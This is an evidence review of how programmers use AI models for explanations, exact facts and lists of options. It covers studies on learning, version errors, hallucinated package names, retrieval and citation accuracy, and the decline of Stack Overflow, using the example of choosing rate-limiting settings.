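Errors matter more if readers miss them. Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to judge answers by ChatGPT and by people. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They overlooked the incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. When they preferred an incorrect answer, they said they did so because it was thorough and well written. A synthesis is thorough and well written whether or not it is correct, so its style is little help in judging its accuracy.

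### Reading one answer or several pages

If a model saves time on explanations, it is because the programmer has less searching, reading and combining of sources to do. In early experiments, people who had a model to use got more done but were rarely clearly faster.

*Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 students using ChatGPT with 21 students of similar ability using Stack Overflow. The task closest to learning something new was to write a program that extracts text from images using existing libraries (collections of ready-made code). The ChatGPT group scored 56.2 out of 100 on this task and the Stack Overflow group scored 27.4, in about the same time. On algorithm puzzles, the ChatGPT group was clearly faster and scored higher (38.7 against 5.0), but it scored lower on debugging (65.9 against 84.2).

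The students said that ChatGPT quickly gave them code and ideas, while Stack Overflow had no questions that matched their tasks. A model can help even when no existing page fits the problem. But the students got finished code as well as explanations, and Stack Overflow is much narrower than the whole web, so the experiment probably overstates how much explanations alone would help.

Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2024), in *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, came closer to testing explanations. They built an assistant that used GPT-3.5 into a code editor and deliberately left out a feature for generating code, although the assistant could still give examples. Thirty-two people, half of them students, each had 20 minutes to make four small changes to one program with the assistant and 20 minutes to change another with a search engine. One program drew charts and the other three-dimensional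 scenes, and both used libraries that the participants did not know. The researchers avoided the most popular libraries, partly because a model would have been trained on much more text about them.

People completed more of the changes with the assistant. Nam and colleagues report the difference as 0.47 more changes per person, but in the type of regression they used, a coefficient of 0.47 would normally mean about 60% more changes. They found no significant difference in the time per change or in scores on a short quiz about the code. People felt less rushed with the assistant. The assistant was inside the editor, while the search engine was in a browser, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to switch windows.

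A newer experiment also found that people got more done with a model. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) studied 55 computer science students who were in or just past their first programming course. The students did three short C exercises with either ChatGPT-4.5 or web search without generative AI. The ChatGPT group earned 89% of the points and the search group 69%. As the exercises got harder, the mental effort students reported rose less in the ChatGPT group.

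The higher scores do not show how much explanations alone help, because students could paste the whole exercise into ChatGPT and copy back a finished function, and many seem to have done something like this. On average, the ChatGPT group credited themselves with 45% of the code they handed in, compared with 81% for the search group.

Reading a model's explanation also takes effort, which people may not notice. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 students to read six pieces of Java code between about 30 and 70 lines long, half of them with Gemini's help. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses mean the main task is taking more attention. The presses were 11.2% slower with Gemini, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing,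 and still about 7% slower during the quiz that followed, when Gemini was no longer available. Yet the students rated working with and without Gemini as equally demanding.

White and colleagues found no sign that Gemini improved comprehension, but most students scored near the maximum with or without it, so there was little room for improvement. The code was also short and self-contained, so Gemini had no scattered sources to combine, and its explanations gave students extra text to read alongside the code. A programmer learning about a subject spread over many pages would have to read several texts anyway.

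None of these experiments timed programmers who only wanted to understand a general idea, not write code. The second premise is plausible for such questions, and people behave as if it were true. In interviews with junior developers, *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found that AI had replaced Google, Stack Overflow and documentation as the first place to look. One developer made an exception only for focused search: "I practically don't look at documentation anymore, unless it's something extremely specific."

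### Questions without the right words

A search engine works best if the programmer already knows the words that useful pages contain. The Stanford student who did not know the term "AJAX" needed two searches. With a model, he could have described what he wanted the page to do and got the term and its explanation together.

The programmer can also supply her own code instead of a description. Suppose she finds the line "burst = 40" in her service's settings and does not know what it controls. She can paste the line with the code around it and ask. The answer can then explain bursts in terms of her own bucket, even if she does not know to search for "token bucket". Her version of the library may use the word differently, so she should check its manual.

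Participants in Nam and colleagues' experiment valued this highly. One found it "nice not to need to know anything about the context" before they could search effectively. Of the 19 who compared the tool with ChatGPT, 17 named advantages of the tool, and a main one was that the tool could include their code in the request.

Even so, using the right words mattered. The researchers avoided the libraries' own terms in the instructions. For example, they asked people to make a bunny sit upright on a chair, not to "transform" it. For one change to a chart, the key term was "annular wedge", a ring-shaped segment. The term appeared several times in the code participants had in front of them. People in the professional group, most of whom were researchers, used it in their questions six times, but the students never did. The students asked about the "legend", which meant something else in that library.

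This may be why the professionals completed significantly more changes with the assistant than with a search engine, while the students' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The students succeeded in 11 of 13 attempts at a change when their last step was one of the tool's ready-made requests, such as a button that summarised the selected code, compared with 18 of 31 when it was a typed question. These numbers are small, and the students may have used the buttons for easier changes. Current models are much better than GPT-3.5 at interpreting vague questions. A beginner who does not know what to ask can probably still get a useful start by pasting in the code and asking for an overview, then using its terms in later questions.

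### Understanding enough to use the answer

The programmer with the request limit needs to understand a token bucket well enough to choose its settings. If the bucket holds C tokens and gains r tokens per minute, the service can accept up to C + r requests in one minute, because the bucket may be full at the start. If she sets both to 100, the service can accept up to 200 requests in a minute. To accept at most 100 requests in any minute, she could use a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains 80 per minute.

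She could repeat the definition of a token bucket perfectly and still miss this. She could also ask the model for suitable settings and paste them in, which might work until someone asked her to allow larger bursts. Some participants in Nam and colleagues' experiment worked this way. They asked the assistant how to make a change without first reading the program, and one was surprised by "how little I had to know" about it.

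Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much programmers learn when they use a model on something new. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week, had tried AI assistants, and had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program switches between jobs while some are waiting. It is less well known than asyncio, another Python library for the same purpose.

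The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that used GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write the complete solution on request. Both groups had web search and written instructions with a short explanation of the Trio concepts they needed. All of them then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

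The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). On the quiz, the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

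The assistant may have saved so little time for several reasons. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit may have hidden part of the saving. The written instructions probably also reduced the saving, because their writer had already selected and explained the concepts that the tasks required, which is much of the work of combining sources.

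An earlier pilot with 20 people partly supports this last explanation. The AI group was significantly faster, and screen recordings showed that people without AI were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin added hints about this syntax to the instructions, and the time difference became much smaller. Much of the time the assistant saved in the pilot may therefore have been time people would have spent looking up half-remembered syntax, but the pilot was too small to be sure.

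### Asking about concepts and handing over the task

The averages combine very different ways of working. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had access to AI into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
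| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Had the AI check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

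Conceptual inquiry is the pattern closest to using a model like a search engine that combines sources. The seven people who worked this way scored almost the same as the group without AI and finished about three minutes sooner on average. Asking a model to explain Trio apparently taught them about as much as the instructions and web search taught the other group. People who delegated the work to the model finished about five minutes sooner than the group without AI but scored 28 points lower.

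Shen and Tamkin think the difference comes partly from the errors people encountered. The median developer without AI encountered three errors, while the median developer with AI encountered one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio runs its jobs, such as the error that appears when a program passes Trio the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. People who asked the assistant only about concepts encountered many errors and resolved them alone, so they practised what the quiz later tested. People who had the assistant write the code often never saw these errors.

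Of the 25 people with AI whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code 79 to 51. The group still scored 17 points lower on average. The nine people who retyped the model's code took longer than the nine who pasted it, and scored about the same. Using an explanation to work something out seems to matter more than asking for one or retyping the code.

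That conclusion is tentative because the groups were small and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Each group had between two and seven people, and the 86% for asking questions after generating the code is the average of two people's scores. The better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts, and might have scored well however they used the assistant. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the study, says in its summary that the analysis does not show that these patterns of use caused the scores.

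### Later experiments on learning

Nobody seems to have repeated the Trio experiment with a newer model. In the closest later study, Balepur and colleagues had students build a game with either an agent or a limited chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1. When students had to pick their own code from two versions that did the same thing, those with the agent were right 59% of the time, little better than guessing, while those with the chatbot were right 96% of the time. But the two groups were about equally good at predicting how altering a given piece of code would change the game. The students with the agent may have understood how their game behaved without knowing how the code was written.

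This study also gives some reason to doubt that explanations protect understanding. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for students who copied the requirements into the agent and 74% for those who translated the requirements into technical terms themselves. The groups had similar programming knowledge. Perhaps the students who asked for explanations were already lost. Reading an explanation of finished code may also teach less than deciding how to write it, which would fit how conceptual inquiry worked in the Trio experiment.

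The strongest evidence that a model can improve learning comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use AI and were given a ChatGPT account, while the others could use any resource except AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher. The immediate test had only five questions, so the first gain was about a third of a question per student.

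The choice of model does not explain why this result is the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's, because both studies used GPT-4o. The instructions may explain it. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to their performance. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told the developers to work as fast as they could, although the developers knew that a quiz would follow. The students could spend the time they saved on writing on reading instead, and those with AI did report spending more of their time reading and searching, while the developers had good reason to finish early if they saved time on Trio.

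The kind of task may also matter. Someone can learn what carbon capture is by reading about it, but much of learning a programming library comes from using it and seeing what goes wrong. A token bucket falls in between, because someone can learn the definition by reading but will understand the effect of the settings more easily after sending the service 200 requests and counting how many it accepts.

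In both experiments, results depended on how people used the model. Most of the students with AI asked it to explain concepts. Those who used it mainly as a tutor kept their gains a week later, while the few who had it write for them did not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that these comparisons were made after the fact, between people who had chosen how to use the model. The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work while they had it but worsened their later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

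Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning through reading and trial and error. One said that what AI teaches is "much more forgettable" than what he would learn by making a mistake and looking for the answer on Stack Overflow. Bergh and Vassar's results suggest a slightly different explanation, because their students who used ChatGPT learned less in the first place but did not forget it noticeably faster than those who used search. Immediately after the exercises, the ChatGPT group answered 41% of recall questions correctly and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

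## Finding one exact fact, page or version

The programmer's question about her library's default burst size calls for a focused search, while her question about token buckets does not. The tests are whether there is one right item, whether she would recognise it, and whether it matters where it came from.

Dozens of explanations of a token bucket would work equally well for her, and she can judge one by following its reasoning and trying it out. But the default has only one right value, and she can't tell whether a model's answer is right without checking the manual for her version, because 20 and 40 look equally plausible.

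Other questions meet the tests only in part. Suppose a developer half remembers an article about a company whose request limit failed every midnight, but doesn't know what words to search for. A model can suggest some. The risk is small because she would recognize the right article at a glance. Al Haque, Brown and colleagues (2024) surveyed 128 practitioners and interviewed 17 for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development*, and some of them used AI to find keywords for a further search.

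An error message with one known fix also has a right answer, but a programmer recognises it only by trying it. If the program then works, she seldom needs to know who suggested the fix, so a model that gives no source can still be useful to her.

A programmer most needs the original source when she is checking a licence or a legal condition, because a paraphrase is a poor substitute for the exact wording. Finding that wording is a focused search, but deciding whether it covers her company's product also depends on facts about the product. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, asked 30 developers to find the privacy problems in a description of a fitness app. Each developer spent ten minutes with only their own knowledge, ten with the web and ten with ChatGPT, using GPT-4. The developers preferred ChatGPT to the web and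 found its answers clear, though they distrusted its accuracy. Its answers were often generic and missed problems specific to the app. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably catch more. But a programmer who wants to know what the law requires of her product still needs both the text of the law and someone who can apply it.

### Why training is a poor source for exact facts

Models learn rare facts poorly and keep no record of which page a fact came from. They can also mix up versions. Suppose the library's default burst was 20 in version 2 and is 40 in version 3. The training text includes blog posts and code from both periods, and many never mention a version. A model trained on them learns both numbers as likely answers to the same question, without firmly linking either to its version.

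Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, measured this effect with about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared models' scores on functions that stayed the same in every version with their scores on functions that were added, removed or changed. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was widest for the most recent versions.

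Naming the version in the request changed some of the models' answers but did not make them more accurate. Adding a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, which Cipollone and colleagues take as a sign that models can use documentation. This evidence is only partly convincing, because the description also made clear which function the question was about. It also does not show that a manual page would correct a mistake about versions.

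One of their tasks closely resembles the question about the default burst. The model got a function's name and a library version, and had to list the function's inputs with their default values. Between 6% and 14% of the inputs the models listed belonged to a different version. Another 7% to 42%, depending on the model and library, appeared in no version. A few of these may still have worked, because some functions accept undeclared inputs.

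Cipollone and colleagues tested models without tools and mostly without extended reasoning. In a further test on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores, but the gap still widened in newer versions. They argue that results without tools matter even for agents, because agents write many function calls in one pass and look something up only when they see a sign that they need to. If an outdated call still runs, the agent sees no sign that it should check the call.

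Running code does not always reveal that it uses an outdated function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs first by accepting only current functions, then by also accepting deprecated ones, which still run but which the library's makers advise against using. Its best customised model scored 26.8% when only current functions counted, and about 5 points more when deprecated ones did too. Those extra programs worked, so a programmer who only ran them would not have noticed a problem until a later version of the library removed the old function.

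Models have improved at this. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of an earlier set of 116 problems that each named a library version, even with ten attempts. Scores on *LibEvoBench* are much higher, but its tasks are shorter and the two cannot be compared directly.

### Packages that do not exist

A package is ready-made software that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that does not exist, which is a form of hallucination (confident but false output). An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

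*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the most recent large measurement of how often models invent package names, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. A 2024 study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The best models have barely improved on the best of 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new group, is no longer far behind.

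These rates are for models without web search, and they depend on the questions asked. Models invented names in about 2% to 3% of mentions when answering real questions from Stack Overflow, and in about 5% when answering questions written by a language model. Real questions may better reflect everyday use, but they are also more likely to have been in the training data.

Some programmers check one assistant's answer by asking another. One person interviewed by Al Haque and colleagues recommended this because "Hallucinations don't seem to compound." For package names this is only partly true, since a second model may well repeat a common mistake. All five models invented the same 104 names at some point. These made up under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names.

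Attackers have not yet exploited this much. Within about six months, people registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, at least one with malware. The researcher had accidentally left the list of shared names public during that time, and saw no sign that this led to more registrations. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists does not show that it is the right one. In tests of small models that run on a programmer's own computer, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names were already on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Many of the test requests were designed to cause errors, so the share may be lower in normal use. The programmer should still get the name from the project's own documentation, because an install command does not show who owns the package.

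### What web retrieval changes

With retrieval, the software around the model turns the programmer's question into a search query and fetches results, usually a list of titles with short extracts. It may also open some of the pages. It then selects the passages that seem relevant and adds them to the request, and the model writes an answer with links.

An error at any step can make the answer wrong. The query may leave out the version number, the search may miss the right manual, the selected passage may come from the wrong version, or the model may misreport the passage.

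In *Never Come Up Empty*, Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025) stored 3.4 million Stack Overflow posts about Java and Python, and converted each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. Their system kept only texts whose similarity to the query was above a threshold. It worked best when a model first drafted a hypothetical answer and the system searched with that draft instead of the question, because a draft resembles a real answer more closely than a question does. Answers from this design averaged 6.1 out of 10, against 5.7 for the best design that searched with the question. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

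If nothing was similar enough, the system lowered the similarity threshold until it found something. This helps with general questions, where a loosely related post may contain a useful idea, but it is risky when the programmer needs an exact fact. The closest match to a question about version 2.4 may be a page about version 2.3, and the programmer would be better off being told that the search found nothing.

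Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested how well assistants with web search handle exact facts. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a warning on a drug label. The assistant they tested was GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family. It answered 23.3% of the questions correctly without search and 93.5% with its usual web search, not counting questions it declined to answer. Seven other set-ups, which all got the same ten search results for each question, scored between 85.8% and 95.4%.

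The facts were chosen because a model relying on training alone would usually give an outdated answer, so search would help less on ordinary questions. None of the facts was about programming, but a setting that changed in a library's latest release is the same kind of fact. The result suggests that a programmer asking about such a setting should make sure search is on.

In 53.6% of the cases where Luna searched, it opened no page and answered from the extracts in the search results. In the tests with fixed results, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Models may read less carefully on harder questions, so the difference may not be entirely due to reading.

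### When a real citation does not support the answer

An answer may look reliable because it links to a real page, even if the page doesn't support what the answer says. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with citations and found that the citations were weakest on factual support. When the models searched more, their links stayed just as valid and relevant, but the cited pages supported the claims less often. A programmer who only checks that a link works and is on topic will miss most of these errors.

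Models sometimes cite pages that do not exist, though dead links are easy to spot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. For two agents that write long research reports, the figures were 13.3% and 3.5%, so more searching does not always mean more invented links.

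Walters and colleagues found more encouraging results for people who open the links. When an assistant gave an outdated answer and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so opening the link would usually have revealed the error. When the answer was current, the cited page contradicted it in only 6 of 694 cases.

In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened no page and confirmed that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Someone else had taken over in March. A reader who opened the link would have found support for the wrong answer, and would have had to notice the date to catch the error. A programmer can make the same mistake with a manual page that is official and accurate but doesn't apply to the version she is using.

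Giving the model the right page usually helps. The model Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the evidence in search results, and none when the page containing it was already in the request. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the request. Measurements inside Qwen3-8B show that, in these failed cases, the answer from the page ranked higher midway through the calculation, but the old answer from training moved above it in the last steps.

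Code assistants can have the same trouble. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes one that failed to pick the right function for an older version of PyTorch, even though it could search the web. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) warns that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with its training. A programmer can paste in the manual page for her version, but she should still check the answer against it.

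### Which questions people take to which tool

The programmers interviewed by Al Haque and colleagues mostly used AI for broad questions, such as best practices or the trade-offs between libraries. For specific questions, they often went to official documentation, Stack Overflow or coworkers. One got a partial answer from AI about ArgParse, a Python library, and found in the documentation that it had left out context and earlier steps. But another said AI could find any niche detail about Amazon's cloud services, which used to require searching through many support pages.

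In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, 95 of whom answered both times. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, while their ratings for debugging stayed close to "about the same". They had come to spend more time reviewing, testing and debugging relative to designing and writing code.

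In written comments, many engineers said they asked an assistant before Google or Stack Overflow, and by the second survey they called this a settled habit. But one went back to the documentation because the assistant kept suggesting methods that no longer applied, even when told which version to use. Another wrote, "I'll always look for a corroborating answer elsewhere." A third found wrong answers useful when they were close enough to suggest what to search for next. Vella and Blincoe did not ask people to rate how they looked for information, so we can't tell how common each habit is. The tools were also much weaker then, and fewer could search.

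Browsing records suggest that people combine assistants with ordinary web pages. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examined the browsing of people in the United States and Great Britain who had agreed to let a company record it in February 2026. On average, 45.5% of a person's sessions with an assistant included ordinary web pages before the first message, and 38.9% included them after the last. With searches, pages were more common after (60.2% of sessions) than before (46.7%). The same contrast between assistants and searches appeared in sessions that involved coding and documentation sites, and again in March.

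This would fit a programmer who finds the manual page with a search engine and then asks an assistant to explain it. But the records show only the order of events, not whether they belonged to the same task. They also omit mobile apps and assistants built into code editors, which programmers use heavily. Both authors work for a company that sells services related to AI search, and they do not disclose how many people they studied. The study is decent evidence that people use search and assistants side by side, but it provides little evidence about which questions they take to each.

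### The decline of Stack Overflow

The clearest change is the drop in questions that programmers ask in public. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and fell another 92% by 2025.

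AI is probably the main cause of the second fall, but not the only one. Many newcomers had long found the site unwelcoming. On a sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the share of accepted answers written by its most experienced members had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before assistants could have had much effect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no early drop in requests for information on Reddit after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out one larger than 3.4%.

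The pattern of the decline suggests that people began taking basic questions on well-covered subjects to assistants instead of posting them. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used a language model to rate the difficulty of a sample about Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects that already had many posts, where a model has the most text to learn from.

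These are shares of a shrinking total. Han and colleagues found that after three years, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell by the same amount, even the number of advanced ones was more than a quarter below trend, so difficult problems are also getting fewer public answers.

When a library changes, someone has to discover that the old setting no longer works and write down the fix. Programmers used to post these fixes on Stack Overflow, where both people and AI developers could use them. If they now solve the problem in a private chat, the next model has less text about the new version to learn from, and the gap that *LibEvoBench* found for recent versions could widen.

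The text that remains may also be less independent of language models. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of language models became more common on sites with more code, partly in answers by people who had posted before ChatGPT was released. Models trained on such answers could repeat earlier models' mistakes.

Nobody has yet shown that the decline has made models worse, and models have improved a great deal during it. Manuals, release notes and source code are still public, and Google now offers a service that gives software access to about 40 million pages of documentation, refreshed daily. These sources should help with defaults and function names, but they will help less with problems that a library's makers did not foresee, which people used to report on Stack Overflow.

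### Whether search has made the distinction unnecessary

Some people would say that assistants with web search have removed the difference between synthesis and focused search. A programmer can ask both kinds of question in the same place, and an assistant that is right more than 90% of the time is probably more reliable than a hurried person skimming a manual. This is a fairly strong reason to open an assistant first.

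She still has to treat the answers differently. Suppose again that she could find the default in the manual in 5 minutes, and that asking takes 2. If the assistant links to the exact line, checking may take 1 minute instead of 3. If 93.5% of answers are right and her check catches every error, she now saves a little under 2 minutes on average, where before she saved nothing. If she skips the check and a wrong default sets her back an hour, she loses about a minute on average. Search has made focused questions worth asking, but most of the benefit depends on opening the link.

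For facts about her own software, she may not need the web. An agent with access to her project can open the installed copy of the library and show her the line that sets the default. This settles which version the answer applies to, and she can check it in seconds. She should ask the agent to do this, because otherwise it may answer from training without opening the file.

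## Listing possible approaches to an unfamiliar problem

A programmer who wants to limit requests to her service could ask a language model "What ways are there to limit requests?", "Which one should I use?" or "Add a limit of 100 requests per minute." Only the first is a request for option generation, a list of distinct approaches to choose from. A good list includes every important approach and its drawbacks. A good recommendation depends on facts about her service, such as how many copies of it run. If she asks for the code, she mainly needs to know whether it works.

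An agent that gets only the last request still has to choose an approach, and the programmer may never learn what else it could have used. It may also choose a different approach from the one it would have recommended if asked. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rank programming languages for five projects that need speed or close control of memory, such as a trading platform. Separately, each model wrote the first code for each project 100 times. The language a model used most matched its top-ranked one in only 7 of 40 cases. The models seldom ranked Python highly, since it is slow for such work, but they used it most in 23 of the 40 cases. The newest of these models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and current ones may be more consistent. Still, a programmer who didn't ask for a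 list would often have got a less suitable language than the same model would have recommended.

### Knowing the next step or looking for one

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, distinguished two ways of using a coding assistant, which helps explain when a list of approaches is useful. They watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry, work with an early version of GitHub Copilot that suggested code as they typed. In *acceleration*, a programmer knows the next step and uses the tool to get there faster. In *exploration*, the programmer does not know how to proceed and uses the tool to find options or a starting point. The participants switched between the two. Understanding the method mattered more than knowing the language. One participant was not very comfortable with Python but knew what the program had to do, and so could divide the work into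 small steps and accelerate through them.

In acceleration, checking is quick because the programmer already has an answer in mind. Participants glanced at a suggestion to see if it contained the function names or loops they expected, and one rejected 16 lines of code after four seconds. In exploration, they had nothing to compare a suggestion with, so they read it line by line and looked things up in documentation. Running the code took up a smaller share of checking time in exploration than in acceleration, partly because code written during exploration was often too incomplete to run.

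Copilot could show up to ten suggestions at once, and participants used this feature mainly when exploring. One participant, who had never used a particular networking library, saw that several suggestions called the same method and felt confident it was the right one. The repetition was decent evidence that the method was commonly used, but weaker evidence that the approach was best, because all the suggestions came from one model and could share its mistakes. Another participant struggled to tell the suggestions apart and wanted Copilot to highlight the differences.

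Copilot has changed a lot since then, but checking still seems to be a large part of working with AI. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 developers do a programming task and then label what they were doing at each point in a screen recording. Those who used AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results than those who worked without it. Some of the difference may come from the developers themselves, because those in the group without AI had rarely or never used it for programming.

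### Five ways to limit requests

A useful answer to the programmer's first question might look like this:

| Approach | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Counts requests in each clock minute and refuses any after the hundredth | Can accept 200 requests within seconds |
| Sliding window | Counts the requests accepted in the past 60 seconds | Has to store the time of each request, or estimate the count |
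| Token bucket | Spends one token per request and adds new tokens at a steady rate | Needs two settings, which are easy to get wrong |
| Leaky bucket, as a queue | Holds requests in a queue and releases them at a steady rate | Makes requests wait, even after a quiet period |
| Gateway | Runs a separate program in front of the service that refuses excess requests | Adds another program to set up and maintain |

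The fixed window is the simplest of these to build, but a list that mentioned only its simplicity would mislead her. If 100 requests arrive just before the counter resets and another 100 just after, the service accepts all 200, because neither clock minute contained more than 100. This could overload her service, which is what she wants to prevent. It might not matter if she only wanted to charge customers by the number of requests.

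A sliding window avoids the problem but requires more bookkeeping. The service can keep one count for the current clock minute and one for the previous minute instead of storing the time of every request. At 12:01:15, three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the past 60 seconds. If the service accepted 80 requests in that minute and has accepted 30 in this one, it estimates 30 + 0.75 × 80 = 90 requests and accepts the next. The estimate is exact only if requests arrived evenly during the previous minute.

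The gateway differs from the other four options because it determines where the counting happens. It still has to use some counting method, and she could build any of the four into her own service. The list therefore covers two decisions, how to count requests and where to keep the count. The second is important if her service runs as several copies, because they need to share a counter. A list of four counting methods could be accurate and still omit this.

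### Why variety matters as much as length

Suppose each approach on a list has a 30% chance of suiting a developer's problem. With five independent suggestions, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if the five are variants of only two independent ideas, and variants of the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Three independent ideas give about 66%, so a list of three can be better than a list of five.

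Once the list reaches a certain length, more suggestions add little. A sixth independent approach would raise the chance from 83% to 88%, but would take about as long to read as the first. Real suggestions are also never completely independent. If they are all based on a single limit for the whole service, but she needs a separate limit for each customer, every one of them may be unsuitable. Telling the model that she needs separate limits would help her more than asking for more approaches.

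### How varied are the answers?

Models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike. The average similarity for each pair of models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

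In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether models repeat themselves more than people do.

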